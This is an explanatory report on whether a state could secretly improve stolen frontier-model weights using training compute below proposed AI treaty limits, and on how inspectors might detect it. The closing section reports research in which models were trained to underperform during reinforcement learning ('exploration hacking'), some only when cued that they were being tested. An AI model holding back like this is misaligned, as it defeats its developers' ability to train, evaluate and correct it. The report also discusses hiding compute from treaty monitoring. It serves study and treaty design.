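# Improving stolen AI model weights with compute below a treaty's training limits

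## Why stolen weights are a problem for a treaty that limits training

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements to slow or halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence, though none is in force. The drafts that include numerical limits apply them to training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The reasoning is that very capable models need very large training runs, which require thousands of specialised chips, and that inspectors can find and monitor that many chips.

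A state that steals a finished model doesn't have to carry out the large training run that produced it. The state may still want to train the model further, but that can take a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of the original computation, and inspectors looking for large runs could miss it. It is an open question whether, and by how much, this smaller amount of training could improve a stolen model.

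### Weights, and how a developer makes them

An AI model of the kind these treaties target consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The program takes in text, processes it by multiplying and adding with the weights, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Two models can share the same program and differ enormously in ability because their weights differ. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Someone can steal the model by copying this file, which leaves the owner's copy in place.

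A training algorithm sets the model's weights. As *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains, the algorithm scores the model's output, works out how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that improves the score. It repeats this a huge number of times. The stages of training differ mostly in where the score comes from.

In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the score measures how well the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text and other data. Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge and skill, so the model acquires both. The weights a developer saves after this stage are the base checkpoint. It tends to continue a document and doesn't reliably do what a user asks.

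Supervised fine-tuning typically comes next. The model still learns by prediction, but from a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example to imitate, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score may come from a person's preference, another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Developers often repeat and mix these later stages, which are together called post-training. The final checkpoint is the set of weights that the developer has at the end of training and puts into service.

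A scaffold is software around a model that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes or try a problem several times. It adds to what the model can do without changing its weights. Aguirre gives the example of a system that generates several solutions to a mathematics problem, has another copy of the model check each one, and uses a third copy to write up the result. A scaffold uses computation whenever the model runs, but no training computation.

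### Why the proposals count training operations

The treaty drafts measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Aguirre estimates that, as of early 2025, training models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft treaty, therefore limits the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. A companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international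 AI agreement*, gives the case for FLOP in more detail. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it, so the limit can apply before a dangerous model exists. Training FLOP also correlates reasonably well with capability and directly with cost, and outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for dispute than a rule based on a warhead's purpose would have.

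*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects the alternative of using tests of finished models as the main trigger, because tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

Training compute is only loosely correlated with capability, for reasons that MIRI lists. Better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from fewer operations. The relation between FLOP and capability is fairly well studied only for pre-training, and is much less certain for compute spent on post-training or on running the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, acknowledge that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can raise a model's capabilities significantly, but still advise regulators to base their thresholds on the large pre-training run. That advice is sensible if the same developer does both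 the pre-training and the post-training, because the regulator has then already seen the large run.

### How theft breaks the link

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate that Aguirre cites. If a state copied the weights and trained them with a further 10^22 FLOP, it would have the capabilities from OpenAI's training plus whatever its own training added, and it would have used only 0.05% as much compute as OpenAI. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million, so if cost scales in proportion to compute, the state would pay about $10,000 for chip time.

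An inspector can judge roughly how capable a model is from its training compute only if the model was trained from scratch. Scher and colleagues describe models trained from scratch with 10^22 FLOP as having appeared innocuous so far, and they leave runs below that size unmonitored partly for that reason. If a state instead uses 10^22 FLOP to train stolen weights further, an inspector could measure that compute perfectly and still learn very little about how capable the resulting model is.

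Post-training can improve a model a lot, so the 0.05% doesn't measure how much the state could improve the stolen model. Aguirre notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, while its successors o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 78% and 88%. Those gains show that a model's ability can rise a long way after pre-training, though we can't tell from them what 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP of training would achieve. They come partly from extra computation when the model answers, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute the training used. Scher and colleagues say that a method that got much more improvement from the same number of fine-tuning operations would be a major risk to their agreement.

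Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can acquire those models without training them. A thief can also start from a model that its owner considered too valuable or too dangerous to release.

### The proposed limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set thresholds in FLOP: the three proposals from Scher, Al Ramiah and Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The other four cover verification methods and don't specify a threshold.

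| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Oversight begins at | Limit on training an existing model further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (declaration, approval, monitoring) | 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | a licence if the change raises capability; no figure |
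| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (registration) | no separate figure |

The 10^25 entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less strict than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten class the figure as a prohibition, but the earlier paper, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, mentions it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny".

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so they would cover very different sets of models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from late 2024, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban that Scher and colleagues propose would have prohibited it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) repeats an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. A limit of 10^27 FLOP was well above the compute used to train models at that time.

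The last column matters most for stolen weights, and only Scher and colleagues give a number for it. They define post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, plus any training, by whatever method, of a model that predates the agreement. A state therefore could not train an old model on another vast collection of text, call this pre-training, and claim the more generous limit for new models. The definition of a training run covers every process that optimises the weights, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Scaffolds and prompts don't count because they leave the weights unchanged.

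Scher and colleagues designed the separate cap to deal with models that already existed, not with theft. By their count, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit as of mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had released or would release the weights. Governments cannot stop people from using files that are already widely available, but Scher and colleagues argue that governments can stop people from making large modifications to them, because that takes many chips for a long time. The draft therefore lets people keep using older models of any size and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The same argument applies almost unchanged to a stolen model, since a government cannot recall a stolen file either.

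In practice, the 10^22 threshold would constrain a state with stolen weights before the 10^23 cap did. Between the two, the draft permits a run only if the state hands over its training code and data beforehand and inspectors from both the United States and China approve the run on site, in writing. A state hiding a theft is unlikely to accept those conditions. It would realistically either stay below 10^22, where the draft requires no declaration, or break the agreement and hope that nobody notices. The 10^23 cap is therefore a poor guide to what such a state would do, though it is still a useful benchmark for how much further training the drafters thought the world could tolerate.

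Aguirre's *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* instead count the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to fine-tune it. On paper, this addresses the problem, because a stolen model's original training still counts toward the limit. But how much further training the rule allows depends heavily on the size of the model. If training the stolen model had already taken 10^27 FLOP, no further training would be allowed. If the model were GPT-4's size, the state could use another 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP, though it would have to register the run. That is about 49 times the model's original training compute and nearly ten thousand times what Scher and colleagues would allow. The method also relies on someone knowing where the starting weights came from, which a thief would conceal.

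Miotti and colleagues propose a licence for modified models that doesn't depend on counting training compute. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, describes the same kind of licence. Developers who build on a licensed model need approval, which is automatic if the change brings no significant gain in capability. This bases the review on capability, which is what people care about, but it relies on developers applying, and someone using stolen weights is unlikely to apply.

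*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, went furthest. It would have prohibited the possession, transfer and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development. A state would therefore break the treaty as soon as it obtained a stolen frontier model, regardless of how much it trained the model afterwards. However, everyone else would also have to give up such models.

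### Four meanings of "better than the source model"

When people ask whether a state could surpass the model it stole, they may mean any of at least four comparisons. One adapted model (the stolen model after the state has trained it further and given it tools) can pass some of them and fail others. As an invented example, suppose the stolen checkpoint completes 40% of a set of software tasks with no tools, and the owner's commercial product completes 60%.

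The easiest comparison is with the stolen checkpoint. If the state trains it further and raises its score from 40% to 55%, the state has a better model than the one it copied. The significance of that gain depends on which checkpoint was stolen. A base checkpoint has had no post-training, so the gain may only recover part of what the owner had already achieved, whereas the same gain from a final checkpoint would be an improvement on the owner's finished model.

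At 55%, the state is still behind the owner's deployed product, which combines the final checkpoint with the owner's scaffold and however much computation the owner spends on each answer. Because that product already exists, it is the right comparison for judging whether theft plus a little training brings a new level of capability into the world. The comparison covers ability but not willingness to answer. If the state's version answers requests that the product refuses, it may well be more dangerous without being any more capable.

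A state may care about only one domain. It could put all of its training into software tasks, reach 65%, and beat the product there, while its model became worse at law or medicine. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do it better than a human. If so, beating the product in one domain is much easier than beating it in general, at least where such a score exists. That could be enough to worry a treaty's designers, depending on the domain. MIRI singles out AI research, because the spread of that ability would make a ban on AI research harder to verify.

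An intelligence analyst judging whether the thief could take the lead would also ask about the owner's next model. Without a treaty, the owner goes on training at full scale, and by the time the thief reaches 65%, the owner may be at 75%. Under a treaty like that of Scher and colleagues, the owner could add no more than 10^23 FLOP to its old models and train new ones with no more than 10^24 FLOP. It would keep its staff, its data and its records of what worked, but it could no longer stay ahead of the thief by using a hundred times as much training compute.

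## Working out how much compute the state could use

The thresholds that Scher and colleagues propose, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, leave a state with stolen weights three possible budgets for further training.

Below 10^22 FLOP is the undeclared budget, which only the state's hardware and patience limit.

The declared budget, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, is close to useless to a thief because the treaty's technical body can review the code and data and ask for copies of the model during training, including the finished one. The body passes everything it receives to the United States and China. If the weights came from an American or Chinese developer, the state would be giving the adapted model to that developer's government, and the developer could compare it with the original.

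Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP violates the treaty, so the state has to hide it. How much compute it can use secretly depends on how many chips it can run without anyone finding them, and for how long.

### What sixteen chips can do

The draft limits hardware as well as training runs. It measures computing capacity in units of the NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A group of chips can stay outside declared, monitored facilities only if it has no more computing capacity than 16 H100s and no more than 1,280 GB of memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, a trivial sum for a state.

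At peak speed, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, 10^23 operations take 73 days, and 10^24 take two years.

No real workload runs at peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for other chips, or for a slower part of the program to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. It is particularly low for reinforcement learning because the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time. The chips must read the weights from memory again for every token, so the arithmetic units are often idle.

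In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. On 16 H100s, those ranges give the following times.

| Workload | Utilisation | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 100% | 7.3 days | 73 days |
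| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–35% | 21–49 days | 7–16 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 5–20% | 37–146 days | 1–4 years |

The reinforcement learning row matters most and is the least certain. Denain and Wu's ranges are assumptions, not measurements, and their appendix instead uses 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning, at which 10^23 FLOP would take between two and twenty years. But they chose low values because they were modelling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips, so a state with ordinary H100s might do somewhat better.

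Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP, but they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the two adjustments cancel out. They call this "realistic but optimistic". That seems fair for pre-training, but the assumed speed is far too high for reinforcement learning if Denain and Wu are roughly right.

So a state could use up the undeclared budget in one to five months of reinforcement learning on chips it doesn't have to register. If it kept going on the same chips for one to four years, it would reach 10^23. That would be a violation, but nothing would look different from outside the building when the run passed 10^22.

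Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 of the cluster's 1,280 GB. Ordinary training also stores which direction each weight should move and some history of earlier moves, which often take up several times as much space as the weights. A state with a very large stolen model might therefore be unable to train all the weights on this cluster, but it could still train a small part of them.

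Other drafts would allow more hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would start licensing clusters at 10^17 operations a second (about 100 H100s), and Aguirre would start at 10^18 (about 1,000 H100s). A year of reinforcement learning on a cluster just under the limit, at 5 to 20% utilisation, would use roughly 1.6 to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP under the Miotti draft and ten times that under Aguirre's.

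### What a hidden site could do

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is a useful case for the hidden budget because Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about that size. Its peak speed is 9.89 × 10^18 operations a second, so a year at peak (about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds) would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5 to 20% utilisation, a year would give about 1.6 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 160 to 620 times the post-training cap. The site would pass the cap between 14 hours and two and a half days after starting. Even at the 1 to 10% utilisation in Denain and Wu's appendix, a year's compute would be 30 to 310 times the cap.

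GPT-4's entire training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly. A state with a site like this could do a run of that size itself instead of just adding a little training to a stolen model, so the theft would save it time rather than make the project possible. The state would also need some of the compute for experiments, so not all of it would go into the adapted model.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Reinforcement learning in one year | What detection studies conclude |
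|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25–1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | "probably isn't reliably monitorable" (MIRI) |
| 100 | 1.6–6.2 × 10^23 FLOP | No distinctive exterior or power use (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| 1,000 | 1.6–6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10,000 | 1.6–6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| 100,000 | 1.6–6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Easy to find (Scher and colleagues) |

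### Whether anyone would find it

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd next to a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

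The evidence for setting the threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on one open-source project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to classify buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less. Four is a tiny sample, and the largest drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides almost no evidence about sites of 5 or 8 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites than Clymer could. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is deliberately hiding them.

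Converting megawatts into a number of chips adds more uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per H100. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, includes cooling and gets about 1.6 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power only about 6,000 H100s. The newer NVIDIA chips that Parshall considers need about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent with cooling included, so the same site could power about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

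This estimate will become too low if chips keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of performance per watt growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. After five years at that rate, the same 10 megawatts would power about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty bans research into more efficient chips partly for this reason.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, only six had comparably steady use. Parshall concludes that a utility could almost always identify such a site if the site had its own meter. There is some precedent in British Columbia, where the electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for. It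 was looking for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and it cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

However, Parshall's result assumes that inspectors can trust the grid and meter data. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that is breaking the rules, but a government that is itself training stolen weights may control the utility that supplies the data. A more basic problem is that a cluster of 16 H100s is legal under the draft, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what the chips had been used for over the past year.

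Some sites would not stand out in grid data. Parshall estimates how many random visits would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of these sites within two years. A run of 10^26 FLOP, split among 16-chip sites, would need about 130 sites. With some 235,000 candidate buildings in the United States, fewer than 3,000 visits a year would be enough. The federal government already carries out roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.

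Random inspection is a good way to catch a state that needs many small sites, but it looks much worse when the state starts from stolen weights, because 10^23 FLOP needs only one such site. The same calculation then gives about 110,000 visits a year.

Inspections work better against a single larger site. Parshall estimates that about 330 visits a year would find a site with 2,048 H100s, because few places in the country use enough electricity to be candidates. A site of that size could do roughly 3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in a year, at least 30 times the cap.

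The authorities of the country under suspicion would have to make most of the 330 visits, because the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection also needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's council, which at first means the United States and China. Foreign governments would have to rely on satellites, informants and intelligence to choose their 20 sites well.

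The state could also use chips in a facility it has declared, where inspectors monitor how the chips are used. At 5 to 20% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP takes between 140,000 and 560,000 H100-hours, or 6 to 23 days on 1,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification methods designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It warns that methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Further training of stolen weights could easily be that small.

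Public records of chip ownership can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips could fill a hundred sites of 10,000, though they may instead be scattered among thousands of small buyers.

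A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. The buildings Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large buildings.

### Where the count is unclear

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that everyone would count 10^22 FLOP the same way. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities, and several of them matter a lot for a state training an existing model.

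One question is whether generating text counts as training when a model later learns from that text. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are part of the process that changes its weights, so they presumably count. But suppose the state has the model write twenty solutions to each problem, keeps one that passes a test, and fine-tunes the model on the kept solutions a month later. The fine-tuning is plainly a training run, but generating the solutions looks like ordinary use of a finished model, which the draft doesn't count as training. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on it, so generation accounts for about 87% of the arithmetic in this example. If inspectors include it, the total is nearly eight times as large. Industry practice wouldn't help them much, since Denain and Wu count the generation of training data as research spending, separate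 from the final training run.

Successive runs are a bigger gap. The thresholds apply to "any training run", and the draft's definitions and training rules don't specify whether runs on the same model add up. A state could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each starting from the weights produced by the last. If each run counts separately, the state doesn't have to declare any of them. If they add up, the total is 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which the state should have declared. At 20% utilisation, 16 H100s could finish all ten in about eleven months. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend the lenient reading, which puts no limit on total undeclared training. A rule that counted all the training a model has ever had would exclude that reading.

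It is also unclear whether an abandoned run uses up any of the allowance of the model that eventually succeeds. Developers abandon many runs because the program crashes or the model gets worse, and they often repeat a run with different settings to find the best ones. The draft classes large searches over settings as training if they update weights, but it doesn't specify whether the attempts in a search share one limit or get one each. These gaps could matter more for a thief than for the owner, who already knows which settings suit the model.

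The draft is clearer about number formats. Chips can work faster if they store each number in fewer bits, though the numbers are then less precise. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, so a state can't lower its total by using the 8-bit format.

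The state can do more operations a second by using numbers with fewer bits. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents takes account of the number of bits, so a cluster just within the limit can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and up to four times as many 4-bit operations if its chips support them. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, reinforcement learning on 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months to two years instead of one to four years. An inspector who knew only how many chips the state had and how long they had run could misjudge the compute used by a factor of two because of the number format, on top of the fourfold uncertainty about utilisation.

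## Establishing what was stolen and what is missing

The same 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP could improve a stolen model a lot or hardly at all, depending mostly on which checkpoint the state copied. A base checkpoint has had no reinforcement learning, so the state can still make the gains that the owner made after pre-training. A final checkpoint already contains those gains, so it is usually the better one to steal, but further training would improve it less.

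The reason is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Jang, Falck and colleagues used in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. For a task that the model passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures is

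1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both passes and failures, when the model passes half the time. That falls to 34% when it passes 95% of the time and 8% when it passes 99% of the time. If a base checkpoint passes the owner's training tasks half the time and the final checkpoint passes them 95% of the time, the state would need about three times as much compute per useful comparison on those tasks if it started from the final checkpoint. Harder tasks help only up to a point, because a model that passes 1% of the time also produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. The state needs tasks that the model sometimes passes, and the owner has probably already used many of the obvious ones.

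The theft of an unreleased model may be the worst case for a treaty. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a released model isn't worth much to a thief if published models are only a couple of months behind it, but an unreleased one could be valuable, especially if it speeds up AI research. An unreleased model may also be partway through post-training. A state that copied it would then have a model stronger than any on the market, with some of the owner's planned improvements still to be made.

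An outside analyst may have to guess which checkpoint the state has. The owner's access logs are the best evidence, if they are intact. If they aren't, the route of the intrusion is a clue. Weights taken from the servers that answer customers' requests are probably the final checkpoint, because those servers don't need a base one.

### What is publicly known about thefts

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the owner may not notice a theft and a state that stole weights would have good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee points out that exposure would damage the state's diplomatic relations. He adds that an owner could recognise its model if the thief offered it to the public, for example by entering a secret phrase that the owner had trained the model to respond to.

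Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting weights, devised by the research institute RAND. Level 3 should stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic stated in its own August risk report that its current safeguards do not cover government attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, suggested isolating systems from outside networks and restricting staff access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow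 the companies' work on their models.

The security failures that became public in 2026 involved code, credentials or access to a running model. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a security test in which researchers from Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos while only selected companies were supposed to be testing it. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) says they guessed where the model was online, with help from a member's contract work and from data exposed in a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data. They could use the model, but that kind of access does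 not include its weights.

A company distils a model by sending it many requests and training its own model on the answers. In their joint advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of doing this since at least late 2024 and of collecting billions of tokens. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

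The important difference for a treaty is that a distiller still needs its own model to train. To get one close to the frontier, it must either carry out a large pre-training run, which inspectors could look for, or start from published weights.

### What the weights leave out

The state can't run the stolen model without knowing its architecture, the exact sequence of calculations that uses the weights. People disagree about how hard this is to work out. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture, though not much else. In an undated forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one person points out that a weight file at least lists the size of each block of numbers and probably gives each block a useful name. Another guesses that working out the architecture could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending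 on how many new ideas the owner had built in.

A rough calculation shows why that range is so wide. Suppose the file leaves ten features of the design uncertain, with two plausible options for each, giving 1,024 combinations. The state can test a combination by checking how well the model predicts a page of ordinary text. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, a page of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. Testing every combination would take about 2 × 10^17 operations, or about 13 seconds at peak speed on 16 H100s, and none of it would count as training. With twenty uncertain features and three options for each, the search would take about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 1.4 years at peak speed on the same chips.

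The state may not need to test every combination. One of the forum answers describes language models as "weirdly resilient" to a wrong component. If a partly correct reconstruction predicts text better than a completely wrong one, the state can settle the features one at a time, and twenty features would take only about 60 tests. But this resilience could also lead the state to stop too early, with a model that works but is slightly worse than the original. According to the forum thread, getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing the design and a faulty program to start from.

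A search can only find options that are on the state's list. Published models make that list much longer. DeepSeek has released both the weights of V3 and a technical report on it, so a state can begin with designs that are known to work at large scale. A model that mostly combines published ideas is therefore easier to copy than one that relies on its owner's inventions. Coding agents should also help, because they are good at writing and testing many versions of a program. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax, one of the six companies, used Anthropic's Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its internal software. The estimate of millions of person-years now looks far too high for a conventional design, though nobody in this debate offers a timed test on an unpublished one.

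Banerjee and several people in the thread expect that anyone who can steal the weights can also steal some of the code. The Hacktron test makes this more plausible, and so does an accident at Anthropic that exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

If the state doesn't get the owner's inference code, which runs the model efficiently across many chips, it can adapt free software written for published models. Its version will probably be slower at first. This adds time but doesn't change the FLOP count, so it matters more to a state with 16 chips than to one with 10,000. The state can also write its own scaffold and measure whether it helps, although matching years of the owner's refinements could be slow.

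A missing optimizer state (the history of earlier weight changes that training keeps in memory) matters little, because a new training run can build up its own. Jang and colleagues, for example, started from the published weights of Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, and successfully trained it further with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They did not need Alibaba's optimizer state or its original training data.

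Pre-training data is also unimportant unless the state wants to continue pre-training. The state does need examples for fine-tuning, but it can have the stolen model write them or collect answers from other companies' models, as the alleged distillers did.

Training environments are harder to replace. An environment consists of tasks, software for attempting them, and a program that scores the result. Many public environments are small. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, an earlier version of the same research by Braun, Jang and colleagues, used 1,273 biology questions and 100 programming problems. That was plenty for an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, but a frontier model's final checkpoint may already pass most tasks like these, in which case few groups of attempts would contain both successes and failures. A state could also try to steal environments, and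 the breach at Mercor suggests that an owner's suppliers may be easier targets than the owner.

Staff knowledge is probably the hardest to replace. The owner's researchers know which settings work at this scale, which tasks improved the model and which promising ideas failed. Banerjee suggests that a thief could extract some of this by questioning the model, if the owner had trained it on internal documents. A commenter on his post doubts that owners train on such documents. Without this knowledge, the state has to repeat experiments. That could use up a lot of its compute, since even established developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Jang and colleagues needed "careful design and extensive iteration" to get the behaviour they wanted from a small, well-documented model.

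### Whether the model could resist further training

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If a model can solve a task but never produces a good solution during training, every attempt fails and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Jang and colleagues call this behavior exploration hacking when the model does it strategically to influence the result of its training. A stolen model that behaved this way could waste much of the state's compute.

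To find out whether such resistance is possible, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to do badly on certain tasks, a process they call locking. They then used GRPO to reward it for doing well. In some experiments the model always held back, while in others it did so only when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested, such as a reference to the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation software.

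| Task | How the locked model held back | Result of rewarding success |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs for AI chips | Wrote incorrect programs | Stayed well below its original level for over 500 training steps |
| Biology questions with four options | Chose any wrong answer | Rose from 25% correct to over 50% |
| Biology questions with four options | Chose the shortest answer | Stayed flat |
| General programming, with a cue | Wrote code with hidden logical errors | Stayed flat after 180 steps of locking, but improved two- to threefold after 40 |
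| Biology questions with a search tool, with a cue | Searched for vague, unhelpful terms | Got worse with the cue and improved without it |

Instructing the model to do badly worked much less well. On the chip programs, a model that was only instructed returned to its normal performance within 100 steps. The success of the shortest-answer rule is more surprising, because the model followed it only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the wrong-answer rule. Braun and colleagues suggest that a model has to recognise the correct answer in order to avoid it, and that training can build on this. A model can pick the shortest answer without using any knowledge of biology.

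These experiments don't show that any deployed model would resist. The researchers deliberately built the resistance into one family of small models and tested it against one implementation of GRPO. In one experiment on frontier models that hadn't been locked, 12 models answered virology questions after finding files that described their supposed training. Another AI model classified 18 to 23% of the attempts as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files explained. But many models reasoned about the training and then answered normally, and the experiment included no actual training. Holding back on one set of questions is much easier than doing so consistently for hundreds of training steps.

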